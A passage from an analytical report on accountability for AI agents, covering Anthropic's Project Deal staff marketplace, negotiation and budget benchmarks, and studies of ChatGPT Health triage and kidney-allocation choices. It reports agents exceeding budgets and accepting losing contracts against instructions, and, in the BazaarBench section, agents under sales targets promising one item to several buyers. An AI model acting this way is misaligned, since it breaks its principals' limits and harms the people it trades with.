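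The experiments are a much weaker guide to newer models. Zhou and Ackerman left out the latest frontier models because of the cost, and Wasson and colleagues left out Claude because Anthropic does not reveal the probabilities they needed. Both the investment test and the moral test used single-letter or single-digit answers given without reasoning, which is very different from how an agent works through a purchase over hundreds of steps. The results also show no steady trend to extrapolate from. GPT-5.2 gave the most orderly moral choices of its group, but Gemma 4 did worse than the older and smaller Gemma 2 on both reflexivity and irrelevant alternatives.

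A test result therefore applies only to one version of a model with one set of instructions, and a developer's update can make it obsolete. Buchanan and Foster have published their code, so a deployer can repeat the test after each update. A deployer who skips this test and later finds that the order of a list decided who got a contract will struggle to argue that the problem was unforeseeable.

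## Negotiation by agents whose deals nobody approves

The preference tests gave a model fixed options and no opponent. In a negotiation, the options change with every message, and whatever an agent concedes goes to the other side. Most negotiations also end in a price, so researchers can measure the principal's loss in dollars.

### Project Deal

*Project Deal* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a second-hand market that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran for staff in its San Francisco office in December 2025. Software agents did all the bargaining. Sixty-nine employees volunteered, and each got $100 to spend. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy, their prices and their preferred bargaining style, and the answers became their agent's instructions. The agents then took turns at random in a Slack channel, where they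 could list an item, make an offer or close a deal. Nobody could intervene once trading began, and the agents did not check with the people they represented before closing a deal.

Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel, with the same people and goods. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting an agent that used Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Only one of the four markets, an all-Opus one, was real, and the participants did not learn which until they had answered a survey. Its agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met to exchange the goods.

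Anthropic was both developer and deployer here, and it chose to leave out any approval step. It says it does not think agents should be deployed this way in the real world. The goods changed hands only after the survey, so the company could in principle have halted a trade before then, but the rules did not let participants do so.

The two mixed markets show how much worse a principal does with a weaker agent. In the table, p is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect.

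| Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Estimate | p |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
| Price received as seller | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price paid as buyer | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | +0.22 | 0.378 |

The median price was $12, so a Haiku buyer overpaid by about a fifth of that. In one case the same seller sold the same broken folding bicycle to the same buyer for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku. The price estimates compare each item with itself across the four markets, so the difference can't be explained by Opus having better things to sell. Anthropic notes that the estimates may still be somewhat too high, because the agents chose which deals to pursue and Opus may have found better opportunities.

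Instructions mattered much less than the model. One participant told his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first" when buying, and others asked theirs to be nice to colleagues. Aggressive buyers paid no less than the others. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews, and the difference was no longer significant once Anthropic adjusted for that. The agents did follow instructions about style. One bargained throughout as a cowboy down on his luck, at its principal's request.

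One agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Anthropic found this a little uncanny, since the agent had guessed his taste so well. The purchase was also clearly a loss to him, and one that no check on prices would catch. The agent hadn't learned in its short interview with him that he already owned the snowboard, though he would have said so if asked.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a sequel in which staff from six offices traded books through agents, measured how much an agent learns from such an interview. Each participant ranked ten books, and their agent ranked the same books after a five-minute chat with them. The two rankings agreed on the order of 61% of pairs, or about 27 of 45, while guessing would have got 22 or 23 right. The market fell short mostly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented. The choice of model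 again mattered more than the instructions.

An approval step would probably have prevented only one of these two kinds of loss. The snowboard owner would have rejected the second snowboard at a glance. A buyer about to pay $2.45 too much for a lamp would probably have approved the deal, because she would not have known what a better agent would have paid.

### Losses that nobody reports

Anthropic asked the participants in Project Deal to rate how fair each deal was. A rating of 4 meant balanced, while 1 and 7 meant very unfair to one side or the other. Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and those by Haiku agents 4.06. An average of 4 does not prove that every deal looked fair, because unfair ratings in opposite directions can cancel out. Satisfaction scores do not have this problem, and they did not differ significantly between the two models either.

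The survey also asked people to rank the four sets of trades made for them. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result. In a group this small, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. Some of the 11 may have been right, since a set of trades that includes something you really want can be worth a few extra dollars. The survey does show that people's satisfaction is a poor guide to what they paid, even though Anthropic showed them all four results rather than the one an ordinary customer sees. It does not show that people cannot recognize a bad agent.

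This is a serious problem for any system of accountability that waits for complaints. Refund desks, consumer regulators and courts normally depend on somebody noticing a loss and connecting it to a decision. If the customer thinks the deal was fair, nobody asks the deployer to explain it, and the deployer can truthfully report no complaints. If the hospital's agent makes ten thousand purchases a month and loses $2.45 on each, the hospital loses $24,500 a month, but its buyer could read the entire log without finding a suspicious price.

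Differences in negotiating ability need to be accounted for when customers do not know which model represents them. The participants in Project Deal did not know, and neither would the customers of a deployer that quietly switched to a smaller model to save on computing costs. Where a customer knows what she is choosing, as when she hires a cheap lawyer, one can fairly object that there is nothing to account for, because people have always hired negotiators of different ability and what the buyer loses the seller gains.

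The deployer is also much better placed than the customer to find the loss. It sees thousands of deals and can rerun a sample of them with a different model, which is essentially what Anthropic did. A duty to run such comparisons and publish the results would apply even if nobody felt cheated.

The comparison would still not settle how hard an agent should press for its principal. Colliander (2026), in *AI ska förhandla din lön* ("AI will negotiate your salary"), relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic has been consulting law firms on this question to understand how lawyers pursue a client's interests while respecting the other side. Who is legally bound when an agent makes a contract badly is a separate question for liability law.

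Project Deal probably understates some risks. Its participants were volunteers from an AI company who traded with colleagues using money they had been given, and the market was not especially competitive. A company that sells to strangers has a reason to design its agent to exploit weaknesses in the buyers' agents.

### What a competent bargainer would do

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) compares nine models against a benchmark from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others do. Comparing the models only with each other would show which is better, but not how close each comes to the best possible result.

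A small example shows how such a benchmark works. Suppose a batch of drugs costs the supplier $900 and is worth $1,000 to the hospital. Any price in between leaves both better off than no deal, and the $100 gap is the surplus to divide. Each side values a gain only 90% as much if it comes one round later, so its discount factor is 0.9. The hospital makes an offer in round one, the supplier in round two and the hospital again in round three. If they still disagree, both get nothing.

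The bargainers can find the outcome by reasoning backward from the last round. In round three the supplier will accept anything better than nothing, so the hospital can keep almost all of the $100. In round two the supplier must therefore leave the hospital $90, because $100 a round later is worth $90 to it now, and can keep $10. In round one the hospital must leave the supplier 0.9 × $10 = $9, and keeps $91. Two bargainers who can work this out settle immediately at a price of $909.

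Suppose the hospital is running out of the drug, and its discount factor is only 0.4. In round two, the supplier would need to leave it only $40 and could keep $60. In round one, the hospital must therefore offer the supplier 0.9 × $60 = $54, so the price rises to $954. They still settle at once, but the hospital pays $45 more because it is less patient.

Each of these plans is an equilibrium, meaning that neither side could do better by changing only its own plan. If two patient bargainers, both with a discount factor of 0.9, haggled until round three anyway, each dollar of surplus would be worth 81 cents to whoever got it, and the other 19 cents would be lost.

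Liang and Xu's game is harder because only the buyer knows whether demand for the product will be high, averaging 80 units, or low, averaging 40. The seller knows only that the two are equally likely. A unit costs the seller $30 and retails at $60, and the two sides have ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment. The benchmark is a Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium, in which each side's plan is the best reply to the other's and the seller uses the rules of probability to update its estimate of demand from what the buyer does. When the buyer opens, its offer reveals the demand and the two settle in round one. When the seller opens, a high-demand buyer accepts, while a low-demand buyer makes a counteroffer that the seller accepts in round two. Agreement takes 1.25 rounds on average.

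The models took an average of 2.98 rounds and reached agreement in 98.9% of negotiations. They captured 95.4% of the possible surplus before any deduction for delay. After that deduction they kept 66.2%, compared with 96.4% for the benchmark.

Most of the missing third is notional, because two programs exchange offers in seconds. Liang and Xu describe the deduction as a stress test, not an estimate of what firms lose. The loss would become real if each offer had to wait for a person's approval, or if the other side might walk away in the meantime.

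### Deals worse than no deal

Some of the agents accepted contracts on which they could expect to lose money, although they were instructed to refuse such contracts and could walk away without penalty. In Liang and Xu's main experiment, this happened in 19.2% of negotiations between the weakest models from each developer, in 0.6% between mid-range models and in none between the top models.

Two older models that do not reason before they answer accounted for nearly all of these failures. GPT-4o-mini's negotiations ended in a losing contract 36.2% of the time, and Qwen2.5-14B's did 20.0% of the time. The rate was 2.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Liang and Xu also put in the weakest group but which does reason. Reasoning probably helps, but the two worst models were also the oldest, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of reasoning from that of age.

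Of the 138 losing contracts, 109 hurt the buyer. The study's figures show why buying is harder. Suppose a seller that doesn't know the demand proposes 60 units for $2,700. At $45 a unit, the deal looks profitable against a retail price of $60. A high-demand buyer can expect to sell almost all the units for about $3,595 and make $895. A low-demand buyer can expect to sell only about 40, for about $2,395, and lose $305. A buyer therefore has to estimate how many units it will sell before it considers the unit price, while the seller only has to check that the payment covers its costs.

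Liang and Xu recommend that software calculate the expected profit before any contract binds. This check is fast and inexpensive, and it needs no person. It would stop the $305 loss, but it would let through every contract that makes a small profit when a large one was available, the kind of loss that went unnoticed in Project Deal.

Liang and Xu's agents often lost their principals money in this second way, by splitting the surplus too evenly. When the buyer was patient and the seller was not, the buyer's benchmark share was about 91% of the surplus, but the models' deals gave the buyer 71%. With the positions reversed, the benchmark share was about 13% and the buyer got 40%. A hospital with full shelves could hold out for a better deal, but its agent would have given away much of that advantage.

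Buying the strongest model is only a partial remedy. When GPT-5.2 bargained with the smaller GPT-5-mini, the stronger model did better in either role, as in Project Deal. Results were less predictable when different developers' top models bargained with each other. As sellers in these matches, Gemini 3 Pro kept 48% of the surplus and GPT-5.2 kept 43%, but Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept only 27%. To know how its agent will do, a deployer has to test it against the models its trading partners use.

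The instructions had a clear effect here, unlike in Project Deal. Liang and Xu told both agents the two discount factors, and these accounted for 90% of the explained variation in how the agents divided the surplus, though all the factors in the analysis together explained only about 15% of the total variation. Still, a number that an agent uses in its calculations seems to affect the outcome more than a request to be tough. One line written by the deployer can therefore move money from one company to another, and an investigator would want to know who chose that line.

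Liang and Xu report that Walmart already uses agents from a company called Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers. Such commercial systems usually have price limits, escalation rules and human sign-off, all of which the experiment deliberately omitted. The 19.2% rate therefore applies to weak models without safeguards and gives little indication of how much a retailer loses.

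### Broken budgets and endless haggling

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents respect a spending limit, one of the simplest safeguards. Nine models bargained over cars, electronics and houses in every pairing of buyer and seller. The buyer's agent knew its budget, and the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost. The budgets ranged from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost, where the only correct move is to walk away.

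Buyer agents exceeded their budgets in 0.36% of negotiations with GPT-4o-mini and 11.76% with Qwen2.5-7B. Seller agents sold below cost in 0.31% of cases with o4-mini and 7.91% with Qwen2.5-7B. Buyers overspent only when their budgets were below the retail price, so the people at risk were those with the least money to spare.

Generous budgets could also lead buying agents to pay more. Many agents disclosed their budget early, despite instructions to do so only if necessary. The seller's agent then steered its price towards that figure, and some buyers paid more than the list price. Even without this mistake, agents with large budgets tended to accept the first affordable price, and the average discount was nearly nine percentage points smaller at the highest budget than at the lowest. A principal who sets a high limit to give the agent some room may therefore pay a higher price.

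Other negotiations ended in deadlock, which Zhu, Sun and colleagues defined as reaching 30 rounds with neither an agreement nor a refusal. Most deadlocks involved weaker buyer agents with low budgets, which kept asking for a discount after the seller had named its lowest price. The direct effect is some wasted computing, but if a hospital is waiting for a drug, an agent that keeps haggling without telling anyone could do more harm than one that overpays.

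These results date from June 2025, and stronger models have since done much better on some of them. In Liang and Xu's main experiment, every negotiation between top models ended in an agreement, and none of the agreements lost money. But the improvement also depends on the kind of limit. GPT-4o-mini had the best record of the nine at staying within a budget and the worst record in Liang and Xu's study at refusing losing contracts. An agent can respect a budget by comparing two numbers, but to refuse a losing contract it must first calculate one of them from uncertain demand. GPT-4o-mini also closed relatively few deals in the earlier study, which gave it fewer chances to overspend. A deployer therefore can't assume that an agent that passes one of these tests will pass the other.

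Opening offers also still strongly influence final prices. Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Rationality*, had late-2025 models bargain against copies of themselves and compared the first price with the final one. The correlation was about 0.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, where 1 would mean that the first price fully determined the last. A sensible bargainer should give an opening offer some weight because it carries information, but a correlation of 0.91 suggests that whoever makes the first offer has considerable control over the result.

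Agents under pressure may also harm the other side. In *BazaarBench* (2026), a test market in which agents trade for private buyers and sellers, researchers gave five models sales targets and deadlines. The agents closed 1,921 deals, compared with 1,457 without the pressure. Attempts to promise one item to several buyers rose from 71 to 107, with increases for all five models, although the instructions did not ask them to break the rules. A seller whose agent does this meets its targets and has no reason to complain, while the disappointed buyer does but may not know whether a person, a model or a deadline was responsible.

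### An adviser or a delegate

Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, found some evidence against the idea that a person should look at each deal before it binds. Their experiment used a trading game from Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*. Three players each start with ten chips of every color. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player has different, private values for the other colors. If a blue chip is worth 20 cents to you and 90 cents to me, moving it from you to me creates 70 cents of value, which we can share using green chips.

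The 243 participants played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. An adviser suggested a move, which the player could accept, change or ignore. A coach commented on a move that the player had drafted. A delegate made the move itself, and the player could not veto it. Players could decline the help on any turn and act alone, so even with the delegate they chose whether to hand over each move.

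When asked which they would choose for another game, 44% of participants picked the adviser, 19% the delegate and 15% the coach, while 21% wanted no help. One participant who chose the adviser liked having "full control". In an earlier experiment, groups of people without AI captured 53.7% of the possible gains. Access to the delegate raised this share by an estimated 8.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for the coach and only 0.6 for the adviser, the most popular choice.

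Chance may have inflated the delegate's advantage. The p-value was 0.033 before Zhu, Thain and colleagues corrected for making three comparisons and 0.10 afterwards, which is not significant by the usual standard. The estimate also puts groups with the delegate at about 62%, above the 59.5% that all-agent groups achieved in simulation, even though people used the delegate for only about half of their offers.

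Zhu, Thain and colleagues attribute the gap to a "human filter", meaning that people spoil good suggestions by editing or ignoring them. Players changed 29% of the adviser's proposed offers, and they made the trade smaller more often than larger. But the study's breakdown of trades fits this explanation poorly. Other players accepted about as many AI-assisted offers with the adviser (158) as with the delegate (160), and these created nearly as much value per trade (3.20 and 3.29). The large difference was in the trades that people proposed by hand, which created 3.11 per trade in delegate games and 2.68 in adviser games.

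The researchers suggest that the delegate's bolder offers improved trading for all players. They also concede that good bargainers may have chosen to negotiate for themselves in games that offered a delegate. In those games, players who never used the delegate to make an offer finished slightly ahead of those who did. Time pressure may also have mattered, because the model took about ten seconds of each one-minute turn, and players with an adviser or a coach then had to read its comments in the time left.

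So the experiment is some evidence that a group gains when its members can delegate, but much weaker evidence that the person who gives up control gains. It also measured only the value of chips. Nobody could lose their savings or a supplier they had relied on for years, and people most want a veto when such losses are possible.

The stronger argument against approving every deal is the time it takes. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, estimate that even the company's non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Zhu, Thain and colleagues instead propose a veto window, in which the agent's deal takes effect after a set period unless the principal cancels it. The hospital's buyer had such a window, since she could cancel any order within the hour. Zhu, Thain and colleagues warn that the benefit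 shrinks if people feel they must check everything. Researchers have separately studied how well human reviewers use such a power.

The parties can also make their own deal first and bring in the model afterwards. Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, had pairs of people negotiate the sale of a web domain. In half of the experiment, GPT-4.1 then interviewed each side in confidence and proposed a revised agreement, which replaced the original only if both accepted. A buyer with an urgent launch date will hide it while the price is open, but can safely reveal it in confidence once the price is fixed. Pairs adopted the proposal 87% of the time, and people offered one rated their satisfaction with the final agreement 0.74 points higher on a seven-point scale.

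Here each person kept a complete veto and had a signed deal to fall back on, and only had to give a short interview and make one decision. Acceptance and satisfaction don't prove that people gained, and the participants in Project Deal were satisfied with prices that a better agent would have improved. But Yang and Nyarko's model rarely changed the price and mostly added other terms that the parties had not thought to include. People can judge whether they want an extra term much more easily than whether $12 was too much for a lamp.

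## Medical triage by ChatGPT Health and the dispute over its error rate

Hundreds of millions of people a week turn to ChatGPT for health advice, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* (2026). The answers often amount to triage, the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care. A person who asks whether her chest pain can wait until Monday is no better able to spot a wrong answer than the buyer who could not tell whether $12 was too much for a lamp. Under-triage means rating a case as less urgent than it is, and over-triage means rating it as more urgent.

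### The threshold for an emergency visit

Nobody can be certain from a description of symptoms, so triage is a decision under uncertainty. Let p be the probability that the patient has an emergency, H the harm done by missing one and C the cost of a needless visit. Staying at home has an expected cost of pH. Going to the emergency department has an expected cost of (1 − p)C, because the visit is needless only if there is no emergency. Going is therefore better when

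pH > (1 − p)C

For small probabilities, 1 − p is close to 1, so the rule simplifies to p > C/H. If a missed emergency is 200 times as bad as a needless visit, the patient should go whenever the probability of an emergency exceeds 1/200, or 0.5%.

At a probability just above that threshold, about 199 of every 200 people who go will not have needed to, but the advice to go was still right. A good triage adviser therefore over-triages far more often than it under-triages, so accuracy is a poor measure of its quality. If one patient in a hundred has an emergency, a chatbot that tells everybody to stay at home is right 99% of the time, with an expected cost of 0.01 × 200C = 2C per patient. A chatbot that sends everybody is right 1% of the time, but its expected cost is 0.99C per patient, about half as much.

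The figure of 200 is only an illustration. An uninsured patient, an insurer and a crowded hospital would each choose a different ratio, and a chatbot's advice implies some ratio whether or not its developer chose one. Real triage also has options in between, such as seeing a doctor tomorrow, and how risky they are depends on how fast the illness can get worse.

### The test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026 as a consumer service that, among other things, suggests how urgently a user should see a clinician. Two days later, a team at Mount Sinai in New York began testing it. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) published the results that February in the *Nature Medicine* paper *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*.

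The test of ChatGPT Health used 30 medical scenarios, each written in two forms. One form gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as laboratory values and vital signs. Each of the resulting 60 vignettes, or short case descriptions, had 16 variants. These varied the patient's race and sex, whether a family member or friend played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced an obstacle to getting care. ChatGPT Health answered each variant in a new conversation, which gave 960 responses. Each time, it had to write a short explanation, choose one of four lettered answers and state its confidence.

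Three physicians set the correct letters beforehand. Half the vignettes had a single correct answer, and for the other half the physicians accepted either of two neighboring levels. The table covers the vignettes with a single answer.

| Correct advice | Responses | Right | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| B: see a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
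| C: see a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| D: go to the emergency department | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

The errors in the top row are less serious than those in the bottom row. In most of the top-row errors, ChatGPT Health told patients to book an appointment they did not need, and it never sent them to the emergency department. In the bottom row, it told patients with an emergency to see a doctor within a day or two in 33 of 64 responses.

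The study's other widely quoted figure, an odds ratio of 11.7 for the reassuring comments, applies only to the borderline vignettes. In those vignettes, ChatGPT Health changed its recommendation in 8 of 240 responses without a comment and in 32 of 240 with one. Those counts alone give an odds ratio of about 4.5. The 11.7 comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between cases, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.7 to 36.6. Only 21 of the 40 changes were toward less urgent care, and nearly all the changes that followed a comment stayed within the range the physicians accepted. The comments had no significant effect in the clear urgent and emergency cases, so they do not explain the missed emergencies.

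Neither the patient's race nor sex had a significant effect, but the data were too limited to rule out an effect. For Black patients, the data were consistent with anything from 8 percentage points less under-triage to 14 points more.

### Explanations that named the danger

One of the emergency cases was a 36-year-old with asthma who had been wheezing for twelve hours and had used a rescue inhaler four times with only partial relief. In one version, a blood test showed a raised carbon dioxide level. ChatGPT Health called this "an early sign you're not ventilating well", but added that the "findings don't prove immediate respiratory failure" and advised seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours.

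Under the threshold rule, a patient should go to the emergency department if the chance of respiratory failure is above a fraction of a percent, so it is wrong to require proof. An early sign of failing ventilation surely means the chance is higher than that.

The other emergency was diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes in which acids build up in the blood. In some responses ChatGPT Health correctly identified early or mild ketoacidosis and still advised waiting a day or two for a doctor. Ramaswamy and colleagues reply that ketoacidosis is an emergency by definition, however mild. (Whether a model's written explanation reflects how it reached its answer is a separate question.)

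The study also found that ChatGPT Health showed a banner with a crisis line number inconsistently, a failure that takes no medical judgment to detect. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message gave only symptoms, but in none when it also included normal laboratory results, which have no bearing on whether someone needs a crisis line. Across seven such scenarios, each in two forms, the banner appeared for only 4 of the 14 vignettes. Critics of the study have mostly disputed which triage letter was correct, but that dispute does not affect this result.

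### Four vignettes and two diagnoses

The 64 emergency responses came from only four vignettes: asthma and ketoacidosis, each with and without test results. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses.

One referee had raised this before publication, objecting in the published reviews of *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* to the small number of emergencies and to the requirement that ChatGPT Health answer by choosing a letter. The researchers then added four textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta), and ChatGPT Health got all 128 responses right. The referee replied that the system now looked better than the paper suggested. The referee also pointed out that 960 responses are not really 960 tests if the variants hardly change the output.

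Adding the textbook cases to the original ones would give 33 misses in 192, or 17%. That figure is no better as an estimate of the miss rate among real patients, because the researchers chose the mix of cases. The rate would be zero if they had used only textbook strokes and 94% if they had used only the symptom-only asthma case. A safer, narrower claim is that in January 2026 ChatGPT Health recognized emergencies with classic signs and usually failed on a worsening asthma attack.

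OpenAI responded that the study did not reflect how people typically use the service and that the company continuously updates the model, according to Pulse, a publication for British doctors. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that real use would be harder because patients leave things out. That is plausible, but patients can also answer questions, and the test told the model to choose a letter even if it would normally have asked a question.

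### The same cases in other formats

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) reran the cases to find out how much of the result came from the test's design. They gave the basic variant of all 60 vignettes to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, twice each. They did not test ChatGPT Health itself, which was not available in their region.

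The systems were tested in several formats. The original format kept the exact prompt, which required a one-letter answer. In the free-text format, the patient described the same facts in ordinary language, the model answered in prose, and two other language models converted its advice into a letter. A third format kept the patient's ordinary language but told the model to reply with one letter. The table shows how many times each system missed the emergency. A range means the two judging models disagreed.

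| Emergency vignette | ChatGPT Health, original format | Six models, original format | Six models, free text | Six models, ordinary language and one letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma, with test results | 13 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 4–5 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 of 16 | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, with test results | 5 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 6–9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
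| All four | 52% | 17% | 50% | 21% |

The same six models therefore missed 17% or 50% of the same emergencies, depending on the format. Every miss in free text was scored C, "within 24–48 hours", but the written advice was usually more cautious than that. In the symptom-only ketoacidosis case, the models' advice to the patient was to check her glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or she could not take them. The scale has no letter for "today", and the judges had instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore its conditions.

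Conditional advice can be better than either fixed answer, but only if enough patients follow it. Suppose the chance of ketoacidosis is 2%, a home test is free and always right, and H is again 200 times C. Sending everybody has an expected loss of 0.98C per patient. Telling everybody to test first, and to go only if the result is bad, has no expected loss if they all comply. If a share q complies and the rest stay at home untested, the expected loss is 0.02 × (1 − q) × 200C, or 4(1 − q)C. This is lower than the loss from sending everybody only if q is above about 75%. Scoring the advice as a plain C ignores the patients who would test, while scoring it as a D ignores those who would not. Fraile Navarro and colleagues conclude that a proper evaluation must continue the conversation, with the patient's replies scripted in advance.

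An earlier study in the same paper had found the opposite. Across 17 new scenarios, five models gave the right advice 63.6% of the time in the exam format and 70.1% of the time when patients wrote naturally and the models answered in prose. On one asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the letter for emergency care in 25 attempts, but it recommended emergency care in all 25 when it could write freely. With the original 60 vignettes, however, free text lowered accuracy from 81.8% to 78.7%.

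The researchers give three reasons for the reversal. First, the new scenarios differed from the originals, and the ketoacidosis patient was much more obviously ill, with vomiting and rapid breathing after three days without insulin. Second, the first study changed several things at once, including the model's background instructions, and some of its patient messages left out measurements. Third, and most important in their view, prose answers had to be converted into letters. In the second study, the same patient messages scored 78.7% when the models answered in prose and 84.4% when they answered with a letter. The researchers have withdrawn their earlier claim that natural conversation "rescues" triage. They caution that each format produced a fresh answer, so they can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in its scoring.

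Their results still count against ChatGPT Health. On the asthma case with test results, it missed the emergency 13 times in 16, while the six other models never missed it in the same format, so the format cannot explain the gap. A weaker model might explain it, since ChatGPT Health was running on a version of GPT-5 mini, according to the supplementary tables to Ramaswamy and colleagues.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues prefer a different comparison, in which ChatGPT Health missed only one of the four emergencies in their basic variants. But the basic variant of the symptom-only asthma case was the only one of that case's 16 variants that ChatGPT Health got right. Their better argument is about the standard used to judge the advice. The doctor who audited a sample of their results did not accept that a patient who can speak in full sentences after four inhaler doses must go to the emergency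 department. If that doctor is right, many of the 28 asthma "misses" were defensible advice.

### Psychiatric emergencies and high confidence

A larger test found the opposite pattern of error, with over-triage making up 763 of the chatbots' 786 errors. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) used 112 psychiatric cases, 28 at each of four levels of urgency, in its main tests in March and April 2026. The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5% (confidence interval 1.8% to 15.9%).

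All 23 missed emergencies had a confidence rating of "high". Because 95.6% of all ratings were "high", the rating gave users almost no information. ChatGPT Health's stated confidence was no more useful. It averaged 79% for correct answers and 76% for wrong ones, and within a given case it did not predict which answers were right.

The chatbots' explanations for the missed cases also resemble those for the asthma cases. They often noted that the person was deteriorating badly, but justified a lower rating because a standard emergency sign, such as active suicidal intent, was absent.

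Weilnhammer and colleagues found that the chatbots ranked cases by urgency in much the same order and differed mainly in the thresholds they set between levels. Chatbots that missed fewer emergencies over-triaged more. The quality of a chatbot's advice therefore depends heavily on its thresholds, and accuracy alone doesn't determine which chatbot is best. GPT-4o had the lowest accuracy of the fifteen, at 42.0%, and over-triaged 65 of the 84 non-emergencies, but it missed no emergencies. Claude Sonnet 4 was more accurate, at 62.5%, and over-triaged 40 non-emergencies, but it missed two emergencies.

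If every over-triage costs as much as a needless emergency visit (C), which overstates the cost of most of them, GPT-4o's 25 extra over-triages cost 25C. Claude's two missed emergencies cost 400C, at 200C each, so GPT-4o is the much better adviser. But a quarter of the test cases were emergencies. If only one user in a hundred has an emergency, then among 10,000 users Claude would miss about seven, at a cost of about 1,430C, and GPT-4o would over-triage about 2,950 more people than Claude, at a cost of 2,950C, which makes Claude better. Two misses in 28 emergencies could be luck, so the figures don't favor either model in practice. They do show that a developer can't choose a sensible threshold without knowing how common emergencies are among its users, and OpenAI is far better placed to find that out than any outside researcher.

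### Ranking patients for a kidney

Triage determines how soon a patient gets care. When treatment is scarce, somebody also has to decide who goes without, and people can dispute that decision over values as well as facts. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave nine models pairs of imaginary patients who needed the same kidney and compared the models' choices with those people had made in earlier studies.

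In one experiment, patients were 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day, and were either healthy or had skin cancer in remission. The 289 human participants tended to put age first, but they made exceptions, such as choosing an older patient over a young heavy drinker with cancer. Two DeepSeek models chose the younger patient regardless of drinking or health. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker.

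Dickerson and colleagues compare this to a lexicographic ordering, in which, as in alphabetical order, the first attribute decides and the others only break ties. Someone who ranked patients this way would accept no trade-offs, which can violate the continuity axiom. But choices among eight profiles can't establish such a preference, because an ordinary utility function that gives a patient 4 points for youth, 2 for light drinking and 1 for good health produces the same kind of ranking. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to offer smaller differences, such as a patient aged 50 against one aged 51 who is otherwise far better suited. On this evidence the models are consistent, and the disagreement is about how much each attribute should count. Agreement with most people is not obviously the right standard for settling that, since a majority's view of heavy drinkers may be mere disapproval.

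In another experiment, people and models could flip a coin instead of picking a patient. People did so in nearly every kind of case, while the models rarely did. The models' choices also varied much less than people's when they had to pick a patient. In a set of 14 comparisons, people went against the majority choice 17.3% of the time, while the models went against their own usual choice 0.2% to 6.2% of the time.

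Some of that regularity is useful to a hospital, because two patients with the same profile should get the same answer. But a contested judgment, such as whether having children should count, could become a fixed rule that nobody adopted or announced. Claude 3.5 Haiku favored patients with fewer dependents, the opposite of what most people chose, and a patient denied a kidney for that reason would have no way to find out. Training on 3,960 human decisions brought smaller models closer to people's choices and made them flip the coin more often, though mostly in cases where the person had not flipped it.

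The kidney allocation cases are hypothetical, and they leave out medical compatibility and the regulations that govern real allocation. Newer models may well rank patients differently.

### The patient's power to override

ChatGPT Health only gives advice, as in the first of the four arrangements. A hospital's buyer can block a bad order by ignoring the model, but if the model tells a patient to wait, the patient follows that advice by doing nothing.

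The patient has the authority to override the chatbot, and usually the time, since she can go to the emergency department whatever it says. But she doesn't know enough to see that she should, which is why she asked. A triage nurse who read that a patient had raised carbon dioxide and could wait two days would probably have questioned the contradiction. The patient finds the same words reassuring, and no clinician checks the advice before it reaches her.

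OpenAI says the service "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment" (Healthcare Brew, 2026). This disclaimer leaves the decision to patients but doesn't help them make it. OpenAI both developed and deployed the service, so before any patient used it, the company could have lowered the threshold for recommending emergency care or arranged for certain combinations of symptoms to be referred to a nurse.

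### What a disputed error rate can prove

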